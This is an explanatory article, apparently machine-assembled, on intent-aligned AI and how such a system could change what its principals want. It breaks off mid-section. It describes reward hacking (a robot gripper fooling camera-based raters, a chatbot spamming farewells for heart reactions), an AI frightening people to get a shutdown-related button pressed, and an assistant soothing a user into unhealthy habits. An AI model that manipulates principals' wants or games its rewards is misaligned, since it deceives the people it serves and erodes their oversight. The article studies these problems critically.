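# Intent-aligned AI that changes what its principals want

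## What it means for an AI to try to do what its principal wants

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. The principal is the person or group the system serves, such as a student asking a chatbot questions or a company that has built a product on top of one. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want, but it covers only part of that field, since a system can try to do what someone wants and fail. A system might also succeed in an unwelcome way, by changing what the person wants into something easier to provide. Researchers have spent several years studying when that could happen and how to prevent it.

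The definition comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018), where Paul Christiano called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, had earlier spoken of "the AI control problem". Control includes measures such as locking an untrustworthy system in a secure box, and he wanted a word for the narrower project of building a system whose preferences do not diverge from its operator's in the first place. Other researchers were already using "alignment" more broadly, and by 2021, in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano was using the more specific name "intent alignment".

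His model is a human assistant who is trying their hardest. Such an assistant may misread an instruction, or fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not know H well enough to realise that H would mind. The assistant may even build a second, unaligned AI while attempting to build an aligned one. None of this counts against the assistant's alignment. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job and, in Christiano's terms, no more aligned than before, because alignment describes the assistant's motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. (He allows that the question may have no meaning for a system so weak that it cannot recognise H or communicate with H.)

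Christiano thinks a definition that also required the AI to be right about H's wants would be defensible. He chose the narrower one because the broader one would bring in many subproblems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

### De dicto and de re

"Trying to do what H wants" can refer to the particular thing A is trying to do or to the description A is trying to satisfy. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* ("of the thing") and the second *de dicto* ("of what is said").

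In Christiano's example, A believes that H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. On the de re reading, A is not trying to do what H wants, because A is trying to buy apples and H does not want apples. On the de dicto reading, A is trying to do whatever H wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so he counts A as aligned.

An assistant can also satisfy the de re reading without satisfying the de dicto one. If H wants oranges and the assistant buys them because the greengrocer pays it a commission on them, it is doing what H wants de re. But it is not aligned in Christiano's sense, and it would switch to apples if the commission did, even if H still wanted oranges.

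An AI with a de dicto aim tries to do whatever H wants. If H stops wanting oranges and starts wanting pears, an aligned A starts buying pears, with no change in its motives. This aim doesn't specify what caused H to switch.

Christiano writes that an aligned AI would also try to do what its principal, H, wants when clarifying H's preferences. Whether it should ask "apples or oranges?" depends on how much the choice matters to H, how confident the AI is in its guess, and how annoying H would find the question. The AI can get this wrong too, for instance by not understanding when H is happy to be interrupted.

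Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to a machine, and he regards "what H wants" as even more problematic than "trying". He considers defining "what H wants" in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour to be part of the alignment problem, and until somebody does this, nobody can build an AI that tries to do what H wants. This is slightly at odds with the essay's postscript, which lists "understanding what humans want" among the problems that are not part of alignment. Perhaps both hold because the builders need a workable notion of wanting, but the AI can then find out what any particular H wants.

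### What "want" can cover

A user who is furious with her sister tells a chatbot to write the sister a cruel email. She also has a settled preference for staying on good terms with her sister, as years of phone calls and birthday visits show. If she slept on it and learned that her sister never did the thing they are quarrelling about, she might want to send nothing, or to apologise. A person's current instruction, their settled preference, and what they would want on reflection can all be called "what they want", but here an assistant cannot satisfy all three.

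*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) examines a more detailed version of this list and finds a problem with each item. An agent that follows instructions literally may do what was asked but not what was meant, as happened to King Midas. In Gabriel's modern example, researchers trained an AI to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. An agent that understood the intention behind an instruction would avoid this, but people form intentions based on bad information and sometimes intend harm.

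Inferring people's settled preferences from their behaviour is technically difficult for an AI. Many different sets of preferences are consistent with the same behaviour, so the AI has to make contestable assumptions about how rational the person is. Behaviour also reveals little about what people want in situations that seldom arise, such as emergencies. Some preferences are ones people would be better off without, because they come from addiction or from heavily discounting the future. Gabriel adds, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people adapt their wants to their circumstances, so someone who has had little opportunity and little hope may come to want little.

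The remaining option is what a person would want if rational and informed. This filters out many mistakes, but nobody can observe it, so whoever builds the AI must decide how to correct the preferences people actually show. On David Hume's view, which Gabriel cites, even a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can have any ends at all, including cruel ones. Gabriel favours alignment with fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral differences, which goes beyond what anybody wants.

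Developers tend to ask for several of these things at once. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, such as users and the businesses that build on the model. The model should attend to a principal's immediate desires, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally", but also to their final goals. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices. It should also follow unstated standards, such as not switching to a different programming language, respect the user's right to make their own decisions, and consider their long-term wellbeing. These considerations range roughly from what the principal asks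 for to what they would want on reflection, and the model has to use its judgement to weigh them.

Technical work mostly uses a narrower notion of what a principal wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the usual one, which assumes that human behaviour approximately maximises expected utility, that a reward function can represent human preferences, and that preferences adequately represent human values.

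### How training turns people's judgements into behaviour

"Do what H wants" is not a line of code that anyone can write into a language model. A common substitute is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make the total reward as large as possible. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, which gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective as the expected value of

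$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(x_t, y_t),$$

where $r(x_t, y_t)$ is the reward for taking action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the present step matters. For a chatbot, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. Many methods treat each prompt as unconnected with the others, so that training counts the reward for the response at hand and nothing that follows from it in later conversations.

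In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Most things people want have no score, so *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead uses a human overseer's comparisons of short stretches of the system's behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way. From time to time, a person watched two video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The system fitted a reward function to these choices, practised using that reward, and produced new clips to compare. Learning the backflip took about 900 choices, which required less than an hour of the person's time, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

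Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's answers. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

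The usual formula for the reward model makes the chance that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}.$$

A rater is equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal rewards. If the rewards differ by 1, the chance that the rater prefers the higher-reward answer is about 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is about 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these chances, so comparisons can show that a rater liked one answer better than another, but not how good either was. Because the reward model is only an estimate, developers usually also penalise the language model for straying far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, training may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving the answers.

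Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with broader human values. Some developers have therefore turned to the users themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict when a user would tap a heart emoji on a chatbot's reply, and weighed it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), who tune Meta's character chatbots for user engagement, found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They made trained annotators' preferences the main reward and used two user signals,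 a thumbs-up and whether the user continued chatting within ten minutes, only to help select training examples.

Tapping the heart on a response shows what pleased someone at that moment. The furious sister might well have tapped it for the cruel email. Annotators following written guidelines can reward truthfulness or restraint that an angry user would not, but then the people who wrote the guidelines partly decide what counts as what the user wants.

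### Incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, hold that a learning system has an incentive to behave in some way when doing so can raise its performance, whether measured by reward or accuracy. The incentive can exist even if nobody intended or thought of the behaviour. Han and colleagues rewarded a model for replies that drew heart reactions from users. Users often tap the heart as a conversation ends, and when the researchers optimised too strongly for this reward, the model began repeating farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In OpenAI's 2017 work, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to the person judging the clips to be grasping the object.

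An incentive can also exist without affecting what the system does. Krueger and colleagues distinguish incentives that are present from incentives the system pursues, since a system may lack the ability or training to find the behaviour that an incentive rewards.

Christiano uses "incentive" differently, to mean something closer to a motive, which is what his definition of alignment is about. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a machine learning system's incentives with the objective its training optimised. As a counterexample, he says that evolution optimised people for reproductive fitness, but that it is wrong to say people have an incentive to maximise it, although they do by the scoring definition. Showing that training rewards a behaviour therefore gives a reason to expect that behaviour from a capable enough system, but does not by itself establish what the system is trying to do.

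Training on human ratings gives a system an incentive to change what people want. Krueger and colleagues point out that when people's feedback goes into the reward, a system can get more reward by making their preferences easier to satisfy.

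## The argument that changing the principal's wants can count as serving them

The robot that learned to hold its gripper in front of the camera exploited a gap between what earned it reward and what the people training it meant. An intent-aligned AI would seem to have no such gap. It would understand that the person judging the clips wanted the object grasped, and that fooling them would not achieve this. If the principal would object to a trick, the AI has enough reason not to use it.

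But whether the principal would object depends on what the principal wants, and an AI may be able to change that. Suppose H wants oranges, which are out of season, and pears are cheap. H's assistant can search the whole town for oranges, or it can spend a week praising pears and mentioning the wax on orange peel until H asks for pears. If it does the second, it then buys pears, and H is pleased. The assistant has taken no commission and ignored no instruction, and H now likes pears and has no complaint. But H might have objected a week earlier if someone had explained the plan.

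Max Harms works on corrigibility at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An AI is corrigible if it lets its principals correct, change or stop it and does not manipulate them out of doing so. Harms gives an extreme version of the worry, in which an AI whose goal is to help its principal get what they want might manipulate the principal, perhaps physically, into wanting something easy to supply, such as paperclips.

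### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The principal's wants can change.
2. The AI's actions are among the things that change them.
3. Some wants are easier to satisfy than others.
4. The AI's aim refers to the principal's wants at a time that its actions can affect.

If all four hold, the AI may achieve its aim better by giving the principal wants that are easier to satisfy than by working on the ones the principal already has. This is an influence incentive, and it exists only when the new wants are easier by enough to justify the effort of creating them. Even then, the AI might not notice the opportunity, or something else in its aim might rule it out.

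Nobody disputes that people come to want different things (premise 1), but it is less clear which of their wants really change. When the assistant brings up the wax, H may still want a pleasant and wholesome breakfast, as always, and have changed only a belief about oranges. If that belief is false, an AI that cares about the breakfast achieves nothing by planting it. An aim that refers to what H would want if fully informed is therefore harder to satisfy by planting false beliefs. But the AI could still influence H's wants, since people can acquire a taste through repetition without believing anything false. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) don't try to separate these cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They use "cognitive state" for anything that affects how a person evaluates what an AI does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The argument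 applies to any part of that state that the AI can change and that its aim depends on.

Premise 2 requires very little, since an assistant that chooses which options to mention, and in what order, already has some influence on what its principal comes to want. According to an argument from 2026, being good at obeying gives an AI the means to influence its principal much more. To carry out instructions well, it needs a detailed model of how the principal thinks, including what they mean by a vague request, what upsets them, and how they make decisions. It could use the same model to work out which framing or timing would lead them to give a different instruction. The AI could then steer which instructions it receives while following each one exactly, and to an observer the human would appear to be making the decisions.

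This seems right about the means. In the 2026 argument, the AI would also have an incentive to use them, but this assumes that it has preferences of its own, which it could pursue more efficiently by shaping its instructions than by following ones that serve those preferences poorly. An intent-aligned AI isn't supposed to have competing preferences of that kind, so any incentive to shape its principal must come from the aim of serving that principal. Still, Christiano's assistant, who gets better at the job by learning more about H, would also get better at changing H's mind.

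Premise 3 is obvious for oranges and pears. It is less obvious that an AI can gain from the difference, because that requires a common scale for how well different wants are met. Someone whose modest want is fully met is not clearly better served than someone whose ambitious want is half met. A designer might therefore hope to remove the incentive to change wants by adjusting the scale so that the AI expects to do equally well whatever the principal wants.

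MIRI's researchers came across a version of this idea in a toy problem, which they describe in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI has two ways of scoring outcomes, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and a person has a button that is meant to switch it from one to the other. The natural way to write down its overall goal is

$$V = \begin{cases} U_1 & \text{if nobody has pressed the button} \\ U_2 & \text{if somebody has.} \end{cases}$$

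An AI that maximises $V$ will try to get the button pressed whenever it expects a higher score under $U_2$, for example by frightening the person, and will try to prevent it whenever it expects a higher score under $U_1$. Suppose the designers rescale the two so that the AI expects 10 points either way. This removes the incentive only until the AI's prospects change. If a setback lowers its expected score under $U_1$ to 6, it can expect to gain 4 points by getting the button pressed, and the designers would have to rescale again after every such change. The researchers now think they should have presented this as a problem about learning preferences, treating the button as more evidence about what people want. One of the failures they hoped to rule out was an AI that manipulates people into reporting preferences that are easy to satisfy.

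The argument depends most heavily on premise 4, which doesn't specify the time at which H wants something. If "what H wants" means what H wanted when the AI began work, the AI can't change it and gains nothing by making H easier to please. If it means what H wants when the work is over, anything the AI does in between can change it. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) prompted the same question about corrigible systems: should they answer to the original user, with that user's initial beliefs and values, or to the user as they are now?

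Christiano's definition is in the present tense, which suggests that the AI should do what H wants at the time. But two different kinds of AI could truthfully describe their aim that way. One considers only what H wants at the moment it acts, so it gains nothing on Monday by changing what H will want on Tuesday. The other plans to serve H well on every day of the month, by whatever H wants on each day. On Monday, this AI already has a reason to care what H will want on Tuesday, and it can influence those wants.

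### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. In their more troubling version, the developer has trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her and supports her in a routine of unhealthy eating, and she really is satisfied in the end.

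Some invented numbers for this example illustrate how much depends on when Alice's wants are measured. Suppose the assistant can either encourage her or soothe her over ten meals. If it encourages her, she eats healthily seven times, gives in three times, and still wants to eat healthily at the end. If it soothes her, she eats healthily twice. By the end she wants only to eat whatever she likes without feeling guilty, and she approves of all ten meals in hindsight. The table counts the meals that fit her wants.

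| | Alice's wants at the start | Alice's wants at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant encourages her | 7 | 7 |
| Assistant soothes her | 2 | 10 |

Encouraging Alice is better by five meals if we judge by the wants she started with, but soothing her is better by three if we judge by the wants she ends up with. An assistant that chooses by the right-hand column has not misunderstood Alice, and it need not have lied to her. It could have soothed her using only true remarks, such as that plenty of people who eat the occasional burger live to ninety.

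"Final Alice" endorses what the assistant did, while "initial Alice" might be horrified by it and call it manipulation. Carroll and colleagues ask whether an AI that has satisfied only final Alice should count as aligned. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* uses an old joke in which someone says they are glad they don't like spinach, because if they liked it they would eat it, and they can't stand it. The joke is funny because someone who had come to like spinach would be happy eating it, and we don't think the present dislike should decide the matter. But most people would probably say that initial Alice's view of her health does have some authority over what happens later. The table treats the two cases alike, so anyone who thinks they differ has to appeal to something other than how well the wants are satisfied.

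Always going by initial Alice's wants has its own problems. If her doctor gives her the all-clear, or she thinks it over for a month and decides she would rather have the odd burger, an assistant bound to her first request will keep refusing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also argue that an AI optimising someone's initial wants can still have a reason to influence the later ones. In the ten-meal example, an assistant that judged its work by the left-hand column could raise its score by frightening Alice about food, since a frightened Alice would eat more of the meals that initial Alice asked for. Using her initial wants as the standard removes the incentive to make her easier to please, but it can leave an incentive to stop her changing her mind.

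A developer could end up choosing final Alice without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues compare her assistant to one trained either on her final judgement or on her ratings as they come in. If it is trained on her ratings as they come in, she might rate soothing poorly at first, but her later, more contented ratings could make up for the low ones.

### Whether wanting not to be manipulated is enough

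One reply is that the argument leaves out one of the principal's wants. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, points out that people always want not to be manipulated, and that a principal can say so. An AI trying to do what its principal currently wants would serve this want too, and would probably rank it above any particular errand. H wants fruit and also wants not to be manipulated for a week, so an assistant that considers both wants will either find some oranges or say that there aren't any.

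This answers the case of the pears if the AI has exactly the aim that Herd describes. A critic replied that it is difficult to give an AI that aim. Developers will probably specify it imperfectly at first, and an AI with a slightly wrong aim might treat manipulation as a drawback that a large enough later benefit could outweigh. The critic also asked what would stop an AI that cares about following instructions from arranging to be given trillions of easy ones, which is the same loophole as before with instructions in place of wants.

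Herd answers that the aim doesn't have to be perfect from the beginning. A principal can tell the AI that not manipulating them matters most, and have it explain what it understands by manipulation until the two agree. Principals would have time to experiment while the system was still weak enough to correct, and an AI that follows instructions fairly well can help make itself follow them better. By the end, the two sides agreed that this would work within some margin of error, but disagreed about how wide that margin is and whether the people building such systems would be careful enough to stay inside it.

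Harms raised a different difficulty. Suppose that on Monday, Max wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he is wary of anyone tampering with his mind and does not trust an AI to rearrange his neurons to bring this about. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should leave Monday-Max's preference alone and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified. An AI that tries to do what Max wants might well manipulate Tuesday-Max into wanting to exercise, since that is what Monday-Max wants despite his caution.

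This case doesn't rely on premise 4. The AI is serving Max's Monday wants, which it can't alter, and a Max who wants to exercise is no easier to please than one who wants to stay on the sofa. The AI changes Max's Tuesday wants because the Monday wants are partly about them. People often have wants of this kind, such as wanting to stop craving cigarettes or to care less about what their colleagues think. So an AI that reads its principal's wants at a fixed moment can still have a reason to change what the principal wants later, and in this case the reason comes, in a sense, from the principal.

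Herd replied that he would both want and not want to be manipulated into exercising, so the AI should find this as confusing as he does, and ask him when and how he would like to be influenced. Harms did not accept that the AI has to share a person's confusion. A sufficiently capable AI might work out what Max would say if he thought it through. If it were confident that it knew Max's wants better than he did, it would have no reason to ask him, or to stop when he told it to. Asking protects Max only if the AI treats his answer as settling the question. If the AI treats the answer as just more evidence about what he wants, other evidence, such as his diary, can outweigh it. Herd agreed that he would rather an AI guess at his wants no more than necessary, which is partly why he favours building AIs that follow instructions and check what the instructions mean.

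The wish not to be manipulated is itself a want, and it can change like any other. The consequences again depend on the date at which the principal's wants are counted. If the AI's success depends on what the principal wants at the end, this wish is another obstacle. Principals who lose it are easier to satisfy, because they no longer object to past influence and are less resistant to further influence. Final Alice, who approves of how her assistant changed her mind, may already have lost this wish.

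If the AI goes by what the principal, H, wants now, those wants are partly protected, because H does not want anyone to manipulate them away. But this only covers what H currently regards as manipulation. H might gladly take a philosophy course, or listen to a clever case for being more open to suggestion, and come away with a narrower idea of what manipulation is. The next influence then only has to be acceptable under that narrower idea. In a long enough chain, H on day 0 approves of the first step, H on day 1 approves of the second, and so on up to day 1,000. An AI that checks each step with H at the time would never find anything wrong, even if H on day 0 would not have approved of where the chain ends.

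### Changing wants without meaning to

In the cases so far, the AI chooses its actions partly for their effect on the principal's wants. It might also change those wants as a side effect of actions it chooses for other reasons. That requires no influence incentive, so none of the ways of fixing the date would prevent it.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that even a well-meaning AI could distort people's values. Machine learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for ones the system gets wrong. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and their moral judgments may be close to random far outside it. A well-meaning AI could give people power faster than their moral development could keep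 up. It could offer them pleasures they can't resist, as some people can't resist video games. By searching for whatever its users like most, it would in effect be searching for adversarial examples. If they asked for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was very persuasive and wrong.

One objection is that a value system cannot be wrong by its own standards, so whatever people turn out to value in strange circumstances is just what they value. Dai replies that values produced by a more or less random extrapolation don't deserve the same standing as those that people grew up with or have good philosophical reasons for. Someone whose values changed because a cosmic ray struck their brain would presumably also say that their new values weren't wrong by their own standards. Another objection is that people can notice when a quick judgement clashes with their slower reasoning,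 and stop to think. Dai agrees that this often protects people from one another, but says that it has failed against cults and conspiracy theories, and doubts that it would work against something much better at finding weak points.

Dai expects that in a world with many AIs, people will use theirs to exploit the same weaknesses deliberately, shifting other people's values to suit themselves. He thinks attack would be easier than defence, because an AI learning to persuade can check whether its target now holds the desired view, whereas an AI learning to protect someone has to tell manipulation from useful information. Cutting off all contact would keep out the manipulation, but also the discussions through which the person's own values might improve. An AI could therefore fail its principal even if it never influenced them itself.

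A thought experiment about a "superintelligent messiah" shows how far the unintended kind might go. The messiah is a wise and charismatic leader who sincerely wants to help his followers, listens to their criticism and is open about his plans. They would regard him as entirely correctable, but they might also drink cyanide together if he thought it was a good idea. In the AI version, researchers build a corrigible system, which acts only in ways its operators would approve of, just in time to save the world from destroying itself. It ends the crisis and cures diseases, and 90% of people soon move into a virtual world, which they ask it to make wonderful. After a few years of improvements, all of which they welcome, they have all decided to spend eternity as Buddhas on lotus thrones, in perfect tranquillity. Back on Earth, the last moral philosopher notices that wild animals are still suffering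 and asks the AI to do something about it. The AI agrees that the people in the virtual world would have wanted to help if they had thought about it first, but they didn't, and now they would strongly disapprove of being disturbed.

The post's author first claimed that such an AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men. A commenter replied by distinguishing an AI that picks actions a person would approve of when shown them from one that picks actions that will cause the person to approve of them later. Only the second has an incentive to create yes-men. The author withdrew the claim but kept the story, arguing that a rule about present approval leaves open where a long series of approved steps will lead. The commenter answered that "choose the action with the highest expected approval" leaves nothing open, since it picks out a definite action every time. Both seem to be right.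 The rule determines each step but doesn't take account of where the steps lead, which could be somewhere nobody chose.

Another dispute was over whether to call this manipulation. A commenter thought that if an AI chooses its behaviour for its effect on people, corrigibility is supposed to rule that out, and that otherwise it was unclear what had gone wrong. One case from the exchange falls in between. A user asks an AI to help them live longer, and it converts them to a religion because churchgoers have a support group. The people overseeing the AI see this as education. Whether it is manipulation depends on the definition, but either way the user has new values, which the AI treated as a means to a longer life.

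Christiano accepts that the unintended corruption of values is a real problem, but he does not think it is part of alignment. He would describe it as a problem about how a society's values evolve, which people would face even if nobody built AI. He thinks compulsory schooling and the changes in jobs, family ties and religion over the past few centuries may have done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. An aligned AI would at least be trying to keep its own effect small. On his definition, an AI that tries to respect H's values and damages them by accident is aligned but has made a mistake, like the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges.

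He also explained why he worked on alignment instead. He put the chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within about 20 years at more than a third, and guessed that in those cases alignment failures would destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future. A third of 20% is an expected loss of nearly 7%, or about 0.3% a year over 20 years. He thought work on steering society's values in other ways might be ten times less cost-effective. These are rough personal estimates, and he called his reasons "entirely quantitative", so different numbers would give a different answer.

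Dai objected that the definition made the problem look less important, since it moved the protection of people's values out of "alignment" and into "competence". Christiano conceded part of this, saying he should not have defended the narrow definition by calling the excluded problems much less urgent, because a definition is the wrong place to settle priorities. He still wanted to study the excluded problems separately.

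Dai doubts that this is possible. A method for aligning AIs might also make them much better at some kinds of work than at others, for instance better at inventing new technology than at helping people think about what they value. Solving one problem would then make the other worse. He also describes an AI that is trying hard not to corrupt its user and faces a choice the user's values don't settle. It would normally ask, but explaining the choice might itself change those values. If it doesn't ask, it has to guess or do nothing.

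## Auto-induced distributional shift: systems that change their own inputs

A system can score better by changing people even if it doesn't understand them. Suppose a news site's recommender only predicts which article each visitor will click, and its engineers score it on how often it is right. Half the visitors are football fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time. The other half have such varied interests that it is right only 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. Better predictions would raise that figure, but it would also rise to 90%, without any improvement to the recommender, if the readers with varied interests stopped visiting or became football fans.

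Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A crash predictor trained on summer driving will meet unfamiliar inputs when it snows, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the predictor doesn't affect the weather. Engineers commonly train recommenders on the assumption that every example comes independently from one fixed distribution. If that were true, a recommender couldn't affect who visits next or what they like, and it could score better only by predicting better.

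The two routes in the example have names from statistics. Write $x$ for the user and $y$ for what the user clicks. Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$, or who the users are. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, and its engineers might notice only that prediction accuracy has improved. Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, or what a given user likes. Krueger and colleagues cite research on the illusory truth effect, in which seeing a fake news story makes people more likely to think it accurate, and so presumably more interested in stories like it. Only concept shift changes anyone's preferences, but with covariate shift the site in effect selects users who are easy to serve.

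Krueger and colleagues do not think such shift is bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data in a way everyone wants, because the drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. In a medical example, the shift would be harmful. A model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk from pneumonia, but this was because doctors already treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on the model to treat them less aggressively, it would harm them and make the prediction false.

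Krueger and colleagues would often rather remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences than give it an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. They don't want a system to stop good arguments and new evidence from changing what people want.

### Learning and steering

Another line of research, on "performative" predictions, studies forecasts that change the thing they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) splits a model's error into two parts. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use, $\theta$ a proposed replacement, and $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the populations that result from using each. The replacement's error once it is in use is

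$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The learning term is the replacement's error on people as they are now, and the steering term is the change in that error once people have responded to the replacement. Suppose a new recommender mispredicts 30% of clicks by the news site's current visitors, as the old one did. It then fills the front page with football, readers with varied interests leave, and its error falls to 10%. The learning term is 30% and the steering term is minus 20 points, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

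The equation is true by definition, but it shows why a firm may be tempted to steer its users. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm minimising the whole expression does at least as well on its own measure as one that treats its users as fixed, because it can also steer them towards more predictable behaviour.

Steering people may also make their behaviour less useful as evidence. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how much an app's makers can learn about future users from existing ones when both groups react to the app's predictions. In the worst case, existing users deceptively fulfil the predictions while the wider population contradicts them. They prove a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

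Krueger and colleagues mainly ask which training methods produce a system that steers when steering would improve its score.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

To answer this they need a third category, between the incentives that are merely present and those that a system actually pursues. Their terms come in pairs:

- An incentive for a behaviour is **present**, rather than absent, to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance.
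- It is **revealed** to a learner, rather than hidden from it, if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training experience.
- The learner **pursues** it, rather than eschewing it, if it actually performs the behaviour.

Developers keep test data away from the system they are training. This hides the system's incentive to memorise the answers but does not remove it, just as locking away tomorrow's exam paper hides a student's incentive to memorise the answers without removing it.

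The news site's recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. The incentive stays hidden if the training method never connects today's recommendation with who visits tomorrow. Even if training reveals it, the recommender might not act on it, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard, or because changing individual readers' interests works better.

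This makes experiments difficult to interpret. A recommender that leaves its users alone might have been trained in a way that hides the incentive to influence them, or it might be too weak to find the behaviour. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that they could be confident a learner would pursue any incentive its training revealed. In each, a learner can do slightly worse now to make its later task easier, and it passes the test if it doesn't.

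### Paying now for easier predictions later

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, both with a mean of zero. One, the steady target, always has a variance of 1. The other, the switching target, has a variance that depends on a hidden state. Its variance is zero if the learner's previous prediction for the steady target was above 0.5, and $\sigma^2$ otherwise.

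The learner's loss is its squared error. If a number has mean zero and variance $v$, predicting $c$ gives an expected squared error of $v + c^2$. The best prediction for the present step is therefore zero for both targets. Predicting just over 0.5 for the steady target adds about $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to the error now and saves $\sigma^2$ at the next step. If errors at the next step count $\gamma$ times as much as errors now, it pays whenever

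$$\gamma \sigma^2 > 0.25.$$

Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the switching target starts out noisy. The table gives the total expected error over both targets for a learner that always predicts zero and for one that always predicts just over 0.5 for the steady target.

| Steps | Always predicts zero | Predicts just over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 20.00 | 13.50 |

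Accepting extra error at the first step reduces error at the second by three times as much, even after including the further 0.25 that the learner incurs there to keep the target quiet. But a learner that counts only the present step has $\gamma = 0$, so for it the later reduction never offsets the extra error.

Ordinary training passed this test. It used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each prediction to reduce the error on the current example. For the steady target, each adjustment moves the prediction towards the number just drawn. Those numbers average zero, so the prediction stays close to zero.

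Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it ranks them by performance, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as how fast each one learns. This selection forms an outer loop around the inner loop of ordinary learning. With this outer loop and a large population, learners often failed the test, although neither the loss function nor the inner learning rule had changed. In the example above, a learner whose prediction happens to be over 0.5 has an average error of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for the others, so it tends to rank higher and be copied.

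### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other unit test uses reinforcement learning. At each step the agent either cooperates or defects, and its opponent's move is whatever the agent itself did one step earlier. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

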